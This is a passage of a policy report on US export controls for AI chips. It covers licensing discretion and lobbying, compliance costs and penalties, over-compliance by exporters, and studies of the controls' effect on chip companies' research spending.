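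Discretion also lets a company keep more of the benefit of its own lobbying. A higher published limit helps every company whose chips fall below it, so each has some reason to leave the lobbying to others. An individual licence mainly benefits the company that receives it, and that company may gain even more if BIS refuses its rivals.

Private access to officials becomes more valuable when official channels close. BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of the technical advisory committees through which companies used to comment on its rules, and half of the companies that answered Zheng's question on outreach named this as a problem. When companies complained to Kessler about delays, he told them to call him to get a licence approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. BIS still answers routine questions. Its staff responded to 35,516 calls and emails in the 2025 financial year,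 about 4,800 more than the year before.

Some companies pay for access to licensing officials. In the CSIS survey, 40 per cent of respondents had hired consultants or lawyers to help them obtain licences. Several had chosen law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to an application. CSIS warns that this puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. A large exporter can use the same lawyers for hundreds of applications, while a start-up may need them for only one.

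Lobbying disclosures capture only part of this effort. Companies and campaign groups report their total spending on federal lobbying each quarter and list the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each. A chip company's total can therefore include lobbying on taxes and immigration as well as export licences. The total is also a poor guide to how much a chief executive gains from being able to speak directly to the president.

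### Did lobbying win the approvals?

The evidence of influence is strongest for the H20, because Trump himself said that he and Huang negotiated its release directly. Nvidia's access to the president therefore helped set the terms. Trump might still have allowed the sales without Huang's request, since his officials were also negotiating with China over trade.

The H200 approval followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. It also followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The administration also had a strategic argument for selling older American chips, which Sacks hoped would take business from Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker. The timing is consistent with lobbying, diplomacy or strategy as a cause, and the three may have reinforced one another.

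Nvidia had also sought permission to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January 2026 rule covered AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, so if Huang's campaign did help to change the policy, a competitor also benefited.

Supporters of tighter controls have tried to reduce the administration's discretion through legislation. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. Nvidia told investors that the Act would limit the administration's ability to change earlier export rules and could let private citizens challenge its licensing decisions. Nvidia stood to lose from the Act, so its description is not neutral.

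The link between export approval and investment is more explicit in the Gulf. When the White House announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, it said the Emirates had promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own. Chip access and investment were part of the same negotiation, but that does not prove that BIS would have refused the chips without the investment, especially as the agreement also contained security commitments.

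Such promises favour wealthy buyers. A sovereign wealth fund can offer to finance an American data centre, while a small cloud company with equally good security cannot. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, defended the Gulf agreements to Bloomberg, saying that confidential licence terms set case by case were stricter than the country-wide limits planned under President Biden. If so, those terms may protect the chips better, but other companies cannot see what they would have to match.

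### The case for discretion

Published limits help companies plan, but they also help chip designers work around the limits. BIS took about a year to change the rule that allowed the A800, whereas the government could stop unlicensed sales of the H20 as soon as it notified Nvidia. Kessler has argued that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology", and a fixed limit can become outdated within a year.

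Acting without warning also prevents a rush of orders. If the government had given Nvidia several months' notice about the H20, the company could have avoided much of the write-off by selling its inventory. But Chinese companies would have received billions of dollars' worth of the chips that officials had decided to restrict.

Uncertainty can even discourage companies from designing chips to fall just below a limit. Since BIS restricted the H20, designers have had to allow for the chance that it will restrict a new China-only chip before sales have covered its development costs. That risk deters harmless products too. Nvidia says that controls make investment in advanced American chips riskier, because a product may face new restrictions by the time it is ready. The risk is real, although Nvidia has an interest in emphasising it.

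Discretion also lets officials treat buyers differently. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for exports to companies on the Entity List, and that BIS itself granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Some of the delay or unpredictability that exporters experience may therefore reflect a deliberate decision to approve fewer licences.

These arguments justify flexibility about which sales to allow, but not leaving an application unanswered for a year. CSIS recommends that BIS publish its processing times regularly and tell applicants when a policy decision is holding up their case. BIS could do both and still refuse any sale it considered dangerous. An early refusal would also be cheaper for the company, which would lose the sale but could avoid making chips it cannot sell.

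## How much do companies spend on compliance, and what makes them spend more?

Nobody has published a reliable total for what chip companies spend on export compliance. Nvidia described its National Security Team and Global Trade Compliance Team in a November 2026 announcement, but didn't give their size or budget. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which compares ways of checking where chips go, assesses the burden on companies by judgement, not calculation. The available evidence is an official paperwork estimate, a few small surveys and research on the whole US economy. Much more is public about penalties, which give companies their main financial reason to spend on compliance.

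### Why fixed costs weigh more on small companies

A licence application is only one part of the work:

| Task | What the company does | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Compares each product with the control list | New products and rule changes |
| Screening | Checks buyers, their owners and any remote users | New customers and changes to the lists |
| Licence applications | Collects evidence and answers officials' questions | Each application |
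| Record-keeping | Keeps export records for five years | Mostly fixed |
| Distributor audits | Checks where resellers send the products | More distributors |
| Training | Teaches sales, engineering and shipping staff the rules | More staff and rule changes |
| Disclosure | Investigates possible violations and reports them | Each incident |

Some of these costs hardly depend on how much a company sells. Suppose two specialists and a screening system cost $600,000 a year, and each sale takes another $500 of staff time. A company that makes 100 sales a year spends $6,500 per sale, while one that makes 10,000 spends $560.

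Small companies may therefore risk having no compliance programme. In a Shipping Solutions survey of exporters, 34 per cent had no formal programme. The firm sells export software, so it has an interest in that finding, and its respondents were not specifically chip companies. In the CSIS survey of technology exporters, 94 per cent had full-time compliance staff, but the same share had more than 500 employees.

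Neglecting compliance can increase a company's penalty. Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). BIS increased the penalty because Lambda had no written procedures, no trained staff and nobody responsible for compliance.

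If a compliance officer cost $200,000 a year, employing one for the roughly four and a half years of alleged violations would have cost $900,000. Lambda could not have known in advance that it would face a penalty, so the hire would have paid for itself only by reducing the chance of a $2 million penalty by at least 45 percentage points. A small company may decide not to hire a compliance officer if it thinks BIS is unlikely to notice it.

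### What the 28-hour estimate leaves out

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its January 2026 rule on H200 sales would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, based on 100 extra applications. That is about 17 minutes per application. The same document puts the time for one application form at 29.7 minutes, which would come to 49.5 hours:

100 × 29.7 ÷ 60 = 49.5

BIS does not explain the difference. Either way, the estimate covers only the time to complete and submit the form. It leaves out most of the work behind the certifications, such as asking a foundry about its production plans, collecting a buyer's list of remote users and arranging laboratory tests. BIS expected a "minimal increase" in the time spent reporting test results but did not estimate the cost of the tests.

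BIS also published no analysis of how the rule would affect small businesses. The law requires one only when an agency must propose a rule for public comment, which BIS did not have to do.

The true figure is probably far higher, but it could still be small for a company like Nvidia. If each application took 500 hours, a hundred would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time employees. At $250,000 each, they would cost $6.25 million a year. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in one quarter of 2026. An annual compliance cost of $6.25 million, nearly 1,800 times BIS's estimate, would barely affect that research budget, but it could prevent a start-up from exporting at all.

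### What surveys and wage data show

When CSIS surveyed companies about the costs of licensing delays, 35 per cent reported legal and consulting fees, 42 per cent reported the cost of holding unsold stock, and 12 per cent had paid penalties for late delivery. These figures do not show how much the companies paid. Industry associations distributed the survey to their members, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

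The best measurements of compliance labour cover all regulation, including tax, safety and environmental rules. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) combines data on the jobs in each workplace with data on the tasks those jobs involve. For example, if a company pays its shipping managers $1 million and a tenth of their work is compliance, this method counts $100,000 as compliance labour.

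"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" found that compliance took between 1.34 and 3.33 per cent of the average firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. For a chip company with a wage bill of $5 billion, that would be $67 million to $167 million a year for all regulation, and export controls would account for only part of it. However, the data end eight years before the first AI chip controls, and a company that sells controlled products worldwide may have much more export work than the average firm.

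These figures leave out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 8.7 per cent of manufacturers' compliance costs. The share could be higher for chip exporters, since 40 per cent of the companies in the CSIS survey had hired outside help to obtain licences.

Compliance takes the largest share of wages at firms with about 500 employees, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Their share is 47 per cent higher than that of small firms and 18 per cent higher than that of large ones. Fixed costs help to explain why the share falls as firms grow beyond that size. The share is probably lower at small firms because many regulations exempt them or apply less strictly to them, and because officials may inspect them less often.

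Small firms get less of this relief under export licensing. Whether a firm needs a licence depends on the product, destination, buyer and use, so a ten-person chip designer has to answer the same questions as Nvidia. The smaller firm is therefore likely to spend a larger share of its wages on export compliance than the economy-wide pattern suggests.

### When would a violation pay?

A company that only wanted to maximise profit would compare what it could earn from an unlicensed sale with what it might lose if BIS found out. Let g be the profit on the sale, d the chance of detection, F the fine and L the value of any lost export rights and reputation. The sale does not pay if:

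d × (F + L) > g

The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction's value or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* compares this with a maximum of $1.2 million per violation for military exports. Wilful violations can also bring a criminal fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

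The table shows how likely detection must be to deter an unlicensed sale worth 100, for a seller that would earn 75 on the sale and for one that would earn 20. The fine is 200, twice the sale's value, which is the civil maximum for a single violation worth more than about $187,000. Smaller sales can bring a larger fine relative to their value.

| Consequence if BIS finds out | Profit of 75 | Profit of 20 |
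|---|---|---|
| Fine of 50 | Never deterred | 40 per cent |
| Fine of 200 | 37.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Fine of 200 and other losses of 1,000 | 6 per cent | 2 per cent |

Fines alone are therefore a weak deterrent for a company with Nvidia's margins. The threat of losing export rights is a much stronger one, because a company under a denial order cannot take part in any export covered by the rules. That threat is less credible against a large company whose products American and allied factories need, since a ban would also hurt them.

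The chance that a violation will be detected is hard to estimate. BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in the 2025 financial year, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The agency also gets leads from banks, customs filings and whistleblowers, so a company can't judge its risk from the number of checks.

Detection may become more likely as funding for BIS grows. Congress raised the agency's 2026 budget by 23 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The president has also asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement posts, according to Torres Trade Law.

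### What BIS has punished

Total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large cases can account for much of such an increase. The $95 million civil penalty against Cadence, which makes chip design software, was 88 per cent of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Indictments rose by only 45 per cent over the same period.

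These are some of the main corporate cases:

| Company and year | Unlicensed exports | Civil penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives worth about $1.1 billion to Huawei | $300 million | Audits and a suspended five-year export ban |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools to Chinese organisations on the Entity List | $95 million | Guilty plea in a related criminal case |
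| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment worth $126 million to SMIC | $252.5 million | Two audits and a suspended three-year export ban |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and software worth $72.4 million to Huawei | $36.2 million | Payment of about $3.6 million in profits |
| Plexon, 2026 | Brain-recording systems worth $180,000 to a Chinese military institute | $1.7 million, suspended | External audit and a suspended five-year export ban |

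A suspended penalty or ban takes effect only if the company breaks the terms of its settlement. Plexon's penalty was more than nine times the value of its exports, based on figures in Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology*. For small shipments, the maximum penalty of $374,000 per violation can far exceed twice the sale price.

Applied Materials had a large compliance operation before BIS penalised it. The company had applied for more than 1,100 licences, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). Its software blocked shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, but staff could override the block when a shipment met an internal checklist. The checklist relied on a concept from customs law that is not in the export rules. Staff concluded that equipment partly assembled in South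 Korea no longer counted as American. BIS found 56 violations, including two attempted shipments.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a misunderstanding of the rules. The BIS order also describes strong commercial pressure. While Applied waited for licences, its managers feared that SMIC would turn to foreign suppliers. They estimated the possible loss at $112 million to $150 million a year for this type of equipment and more than $1 billion a year for all of its business with SMIC.

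The maximum fine did not depend on that wider business. If Applied had 45 per cent of its revenue left after production costs, keeping all of SMIC's business for a year would have been worth about $450 million, well above the $252.5 million penalty. BIS did not conclude that Applied had made this calculation, and the company had applied for licences while it shipped. But a fine based only on the illegal shipments can be too small when those shipments help to keep a valuable customer.

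The settlement requires Applied to audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027 and give BIS the results. According to BIS (2026), the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied. An audit could catch a mistaken checklist if the auditors examine the legal reasoning behind it as well as whether staff followed it.

After reporting its own violations, Bosch received a penalty of half the value of the exports, compared with twice the value for Applied. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Bosch, citing its disclosure, cooperation and improvements to its controls, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

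If disclosure reliably reduced a fine from 200 to 50, a company that found a violation would do better to report it whenever the chance of detection exceeded 25 per cent. The possibility of losing export rights would make disclosure worthwhile at a lower chance. But companies cannot be sure of the discount. Supply Chain Dive reported that in 2024 GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 fine over $17.1 million of shipments to a company linked to SMIC, or 3 per cent of their value. Because fines vary so widely, companies cannot easily decide how much compliance spending a fine would justify.

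Individuals also have their own reasons to be cautious. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. A manager facing that risk may refuse a sale that the company's shareholders would accept.

### Why companies refuse lawful sales

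Over-compliance means giving up lawful business for fear of breaking a rule. A company can profit from it even when most of the customers it refuses have done nothing wrong.

Suppose that a sale would earn 20 and that a violation would cost 1,200 if BIS detected it, which it would do half the time. The expected loss from selling to a prohibited user is then 600. The company should refuse any customer that it thinks has more than a 3.3 per cent chance of being one:

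20 ÷ 600 = 0.033

If each customer in a group has a 4 per cent chance of being unlawful, a company that refuses the whole group turns away, on average, 24 lawful customers for every unlawful one. When chips are scarce, the company loses almost nothing by refusing them, and the refused customers bear most of the loss.

Vague standards of knowledge make the problem worse. Under the rules, a company knows something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true or deliberately avoids the facts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Investigations*. BIS can impose many civil penalties without showing that a company intended to break the rules. Carlson and Huneke (2025), in *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*, describe BIS as emphasising a broader reading of knowledge, which leaves companies less certain that their usual checks will protect them.

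Checking that a customer is not on the restricted-party lists may not be enough. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company, apparently found no match for its Russian customer, but its industrial parts needed a licence for Russia anyway. It agreed to pay $1 million over exports worth about $265,000, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items*. The company had also carried on despite a warning sign, its bank's refusal of payments linked to the customer.

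Further checks can reduce doubt, but they cost money and may not settle the question. For example, the ownership checks BIS introduced in November 2026 may be inconclusive because a foreign data centre may be unable to disclose its customers' owners. Lawyers also encourage companies to document their decisions. Huneke, in *Trump’s AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement*, advises them to reassess their risks in a way they can show to their boards and, if necessary, to BIS. A documented refusal is much easier to defend than a sale that later goes wrong, and some American suppliers have dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not target.

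BIS could reduce over-compliance by listing the checks suppliers must make and promising not to penalise those that make them honestly. But a fixed list would also show smugglers which checks they had to pass. It could encourage suppliers to ignore warning signs outside the list, which a broad definition of knowledge is meant to prevent.

### Nvidia's response to scrutiny

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, offers some evidence of whether scrutiny changes what a company sells. The Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to the government statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

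The no-sell list works as a control if it stops every sale to the customer, including sales through other suppliers. The timing suggests that the government's request prompted Nvidia to act, although Nvidia may also have had its own concerns. If the request did prompt Nvidia, it had the effect a fine is meant to have, without the government imposing one. But the request came at least four months after the investigation began, and the statement does not show whether Nvidia's earlier checks had raised any concerns.

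The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, but the statement announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If she is right, Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed before the government restricted it.

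On 17 November 2026, amid growing scrutiny of its sales in Southeast Asia, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The committee has three directors and will meet at least once a quarter. The National Security Team and the Global Trade Compliance Team report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on daily operations. The committee will hire independent experts in law, national security and trade compliance.

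The direct reporting line could help, because compliance staff can take a concern to directors without first persuading the managers responsible for sales. Outside lawyers might also catch the kind of legal error that Applied made. But a committee that meets quarterly can't review individual orders, so its value depends on the authority of the staff below it.

Nvidia did not immediately answer when asked whether its export control committee could halt sales or only pass concerns to the chief executive and the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*. Alex Jacquez of the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative questioned how much of the change was "theater" and how much was a real review of the company's practices. Better evidence of a real change would include the number of orders compliance staff had stopped, the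 size of their budget and whether the outside experts' findings had changed any sales. Nvidia halted its licensed Hopper shipments to China on the day it announced the committee, but did not say the committee had made that decision.

### Is the spending part of the policy?

Officials under both recent administrations have treated compliance spending as a goal of enforcement. Matthew Axelrod, who led BIS enforcement under President Biden, said penalties were a signal to companies to build effective programmes "on the front end", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*. His successor, David Peters, has argued that current fines are too low to create "a culture of compliance in companies".

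On this view, a chip company that hires investigators to check a data centre is paying to reduce a risk that its own sales create. If it didn't, the government would have to do more of the checking or accept that more chips would reach prohibited users. A company also knows its customers and products better than BIS does, so it can often check them more cheaply. Even some over-compliance could be worthwhile if a single diverted shipment would do much more harm than a few refused sales.

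Anti-bribery law gives this argument some support. American companies invested heavily in compliance after Siemens agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement with the US and German authorities in 2008, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion*. The institute sells compliance training, and one example cannot show how much of the increase came from the settlement. Still, a very large penalty plausibly changes the behaviour of companies that did not have to pay it.

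The Applied case shows that higher spending does not necessarily mean better control. BIS also affects how much protection companies get for their money. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that the agency has curtailed communication between its staff and industry while promising a dramatic increase in enforcement. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that official training and outreach have slowed as well. Companies then have to pay private advisers to interpret rules that officials could have explained to everyone at once.

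Powers (2026) argues in *Mind the Gap* for keeping the compliance burden manageable as enforcement grows. Clearer guidance would let companies spend less on working out what BIS wants and more on finding prohibited buyers. Hiring a law firm just to learn the status of a licence application, for example, doesn't help a company detect those buyers.

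## Have export controls reduced research by the companies that sell?

If export controls take money or engineers away from research, affected companies should eventually spend less on research, file fewer patents or launch weaker products than similar companies. The evidence is mixed. American companies whose Chinese customers were put on a US restricted list lost sales, and some studies found that they also became less innovative. Chip companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased their research spending much faster than other chip companies, although the AI boom makes that comparison hard to interpret. None of these studies measured how much engineering time moved to compliance.

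### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The most detailed study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They used a database of business relationships to find American companies that were supplying Chinese organisations when BIS added those organisations to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They then measured the share prices of 156 suppliers around the announcements, made between 2010 and 2022.

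For most other outcomes they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in affected companies with that in similar unaffected ones. If affected suppliers' sales grew by 2 per cent while similar companies' sales grew by 10 per cent, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 8 per cent. The comparison companies were similar in size, belonged to the same industry and also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists.

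The table gives the estimates from the paper's February 2025 revision. All except the share price estimate cover up to three years after a listing.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share price after 20 days, allowing for market movements | Down 2.5 per cent |
| Revenue | Down about 8 per cent |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Employees | Down about 7 per cent |
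| Bank loans for a fixed term | Down about 47 per cent |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | Up 50 to 75 per cent |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | Down about 40 per cent |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The paper's text says new Chinese relationships fell by 60 to 68 per cent, but its regression results imply a fall of 38 to 41 per cent. The difference seems to come from a minus sign left out when the regression coefficients were converted to percentages.

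The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which Crosignani and colleagues multiplied by the number of suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. A few very large companies raise that average. The median supplier had assets of $1.9 billion, compared with a mean of $15 billion, so the typical loss was probably far below $857 million. The losses come from more than a decade of export-control listings in many industries, although CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes them to the October 2022 chip rule.

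Suppliers also lost Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would resell goods to listed companies or would soon be listed themselves. If so, some of the lost business resulted from over-compliance. But the database does not show who ended each relationship, so some Chinese customers may have left because they no longer trusted American companies to keep supplying them.

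The researchers did not test research spending. Lower profit does not show that companies cut it, because they deduct research costs before they calculate operating profit. Suppose that a supplier has sales of 100, spends 15 on research and 70 on everything else, and makes a profit of 15. If its sales fall by 8 and its other costs fall by 4, its profit drops to 11:

92 − 15 − 66 = 11

That is a fall of 27 per cent without any cut in research. The pattern in the table would therefore fit both a company that protected its research budget and one that cut research along with other costs. Stable capital spending does not show which happened, because it mostly pays for buildings and machines.

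The estimates may also be somewhat too large. BIS sometimes listed several branches of a Chinese company at different times. In those cases the researchers kept a supplier only if its shares had reacted worst to the first listing, which favours suppliers that the first listing hurt. This rule removed 17 of 156 cases, and the researchers say that including them gives similar but less precise results.

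Patent studies offer more direct evidence on innovation. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied 160 American suppliers of companies on the Entity List and found that the suppliers' innovation declined after the listings. They measured innovation by counting patent applications and later citations, comparing patents with past research spending, and estimating each patent's value from share prices. The last measure could fall even if the inventions were just as good, because the suppliers' shares fell by 2.93 per cent around the listings. The conference poster presenting these results does not give the size of the decline in innovation, which could be small.

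*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) matched companies affected by export controls with similar unaffected ones, then compared how they changed over time. It found that the controls reduced innovation by American suppliers, according to *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a trade study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

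Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that US sanctions in a technology field reduced patenting by American companies with Chinese collaborators. These companies may have lost ideas and research partners as well as customers, so the fall in patents need not have come from lost sales or paperwork. A simpler licence application would not bring those partners back if the rules still discouraged collaboration.

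### Why chip companies spent more on research

The suppliers in the New York Fed study could not replace their lost customers within three years. AI chip companies were much better placed after 2022, because demand for their products was growing very quickly.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, an index of chip company shares, in September 2024. CSIS used each company's statements to investors to decide whether the controls had affected it. It then compared totals for the two years before and the two years after the listing of Huawei in May 2019, and did the same for the chip controls of October 2022.

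| Measure | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 listing | Up about 30 per cent | Up about 30 per cent |
| Patent filings after the 2019 listing | Up 21 per cent | Up 12 per cent |
| Research spending after the 2022 controls | Up 68 per cent | Up 27 per cent |

CSIS could not compare patents after the 2022 controls because patent offices usually publish applications only after 18 months.

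The AI boom could explain the gap between 68 and 27 per cent, so the gap does not show that the controls increased research, or even that they did no harm. BIS aimed the 2022 controls at the chips and equipment behind AI data centres, so the companies affected were also those most likely to profit from the boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls began, and demand for those products rose sharply. The other companies in the index make many products that benefited much less.

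Suppose that the affected companies would have raised research spending by 80 per cent without the controls, and that lost Chinese sales reduced the increase to 68 per cent. For every 100 they had spent before, the controls would have cost 12 in research:

180 − 168 = 12

The comparison with other chip companies would still show the affected companies 41 percentage points ahead. To find the true effect of the controls, a researcher would need to compare the affected companies with others equally exposed to the AI boom but not to the controls. Hardly any such companies exist, because BIS controls almost every leading AI chip.

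CSIS itself offers the boom as an explanation, along with government subsidies for the chip industry and the companies' large market shares and profits. It also points out that the sellers could still work with the most demanding customers, since the largest AI companies and data centre operators are American.

The 2019 comparison is more useful because it predates the boom. Research spending grew at about the same pace in both groups, which suggests that losing some or all of Huawei's business did not lead to large cuts. But two years is a short time in chip design, and some of the patents filed then came from research that began before the listing.

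The choice of companies may also hide some damage, because a company that export controls had badly weakened would have been less likely to still be in the index in September 2024. CSIS found no case in which managers told investors that the controls had reduced innovation, but managers have good reason to sound confident on investor calls. The same companies have reason to stress the harm when they speak to the government.

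In an undergraduate thesis at the University of South Carolina, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) applied difference-in-differences to the October 2022 controls. She found no significant effect on research spending or on "other intangibles", an accounting category that includes patents, trademarks and copyrights. Other intangibles are a weak measure of new inventions, because American accounting rules generally put purchased patents on the balance sheet but not the value of patents a company develops itself. The AI boom could also have hidden a negative effect.

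"No significant effect" does not mean no effect, especially in an industry with few companies. Suppose that a study compares 10 affected chip companies with 20 others, and that growth in research spending typically varies by 40 percentage points from one company to another. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the difference between the groups, would be:

40 × √(1/10 + 1/20) = 15.5 percentage points

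Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error. This study could therefore miss a 20-point reduction in research growth, which would matter a great deal to the industry.

### What if American companies lost the whole Chinese market?

Some of the largest estimates of lost research come from models of events that have not happened. *Decoupling Risks*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimates what would happen if American chip companies lost all their sales to China. ITIF says that this scenario is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much narrower.

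The calculation starts with Chinese chip purchases of $151.3 billion in 2024, of which American companies supplied 50.7 per cent. Losing these sales would cost them about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF then assumes that research stays at 17.7 per cent of revenue, the industry's share in 2024:

$76.7 billion × 0.177 = $13.6 billion

In the model, research spending would fall by roughly a quarter, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion. The model assumes that every dollar of lost revenue reduces research spending by 17.7 cents, and does not test whether companies cut research when they lose sales.

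ITIF considers this cautious, because it expects companies to cut research by a larger proportion than their revenue falls. But a chip company may instead protect research and accept a lower profit, because it will soon have little to sell if it stops developing new products. Nvidia lost, or expected to lose, about $10.5 billion of H20 sales in two quarters of 2025. At ITIF's rate, that would have cut research spending by almost $1.9 billion. Yet Nvidia's research spending was growing quickly in 2026. It might have grown faster with the H20 revenue, but the company's growth elsewhere far outweighed any loss.

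The model also assumes that American companies find no other buyers for the chips, while foreign rivals take over all the lost sales. It leaves out the US rules that cover foreign chips made with American technology, which would stop rivals from selling some of the same products. These assumptions are most reasonable for ordinary chips that many companies can make, but they fit AI chips poorly when American customers are waiting to buy them.

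A milder version of ITIF's model is closer to what the government has done. If blacklisting particular Chinese companies cost the industry 10 per cent of its Chinese revenue, research spending would fall by about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 per cent. Even five years after a complete break with China, American companies in the model would spend about $57 billion on research, slightly more than in 2024, compared with $72 billion if they had kept the Chinese market.

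### Do foreign competitors gain the research money?

An American company can fall behind without cutting research if a foreign competitor takes its customers and spends the revenue on better products. In the worst case described by CSIS, lost sales raise the cost of each remaining chip and leave less money for research, which leads to more lost sales.

Bonnet and colleagues looked for a shift towards foreign suppliers in monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. They studied exports of 32 types of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies. For each product that the US had controlled, they compared exports to China with exports of the same product to other countries, and with exports to China of products that the US had not controlled.

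The controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 per cent, about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 per cent would have. American equipment exports did not change significantly. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan.

American equipment exports held up, so these exporters did not simply take existing sales from American companies. Chinese factories bought far more equipment overall, perhaps because they expected tighter restrictions, and foreign suppliers made most of the additional sales. If those suppliers spent 15 per cent of the extra revenue on research, they would have about $1.7 billion more a year to compete with companies such as Applied Materials. Some of the increase may be temporary, because factories that buy equipment early will need less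 later.

Trade figures measure chip designers' sales poorly. When Nvidia sends a chip from Taiwan to China, customs officials count it as a Taiwanese export, although an American company earns the revenue. Taiwan was in fact the only other economy in the study whose chip and equipment exports to China fell. Similarly, some of the equipment exported from Singapore may have come from American-owned factories there. The broad product categories also mix controlled chips with ordinary ones.

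CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed paper's authors, accepts that controls reduce American companies' profits but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more. On this view, a lost sale does little harm if nobody else can make it, so allied governments should impose the same controls. Shared controls would protect American companies' market share but would not replace the lost revenue, so a company that depended on that revenue for research might still have to spend less on it.

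### Has compliance work taken staff away from research?

When BIS lists a Chinese customer, the supplier loses orders and also has to check its other customers more carefully. The studies of suppliers therefore cannot separate the effect of lost sales on patenting from the effect of compliance work.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that controls may affect more than the restricted sales. It examines US restrictions on certain exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies became less likely to export the restricted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries.

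Compliance work is one possible reason, because a small export department that spends months on the Russian rules has less time to find customers in Brazil. But a company that loses its Russian revenue may also have less money for selling elsewhere, so the result does not show that compliance was the cause.

Basker and Kamal also found that the affected companies' average payroll fell. If these companies hired compliance staff, the extra wages were less than what they saved on other employees. The New York Fed study also found fewer employees. Neither result shows whether engineers were among those who left.

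Any direct effect on research may be too small for these methods to detect. In the national study of compliance labour, all regulation together took only a few per cent of wages. Suppose that export rules alone took 1 per cent of a chip designer's wages, that research staff received 60 per cent of its wages, and that the company took the whole cost from them. Research would fall by:

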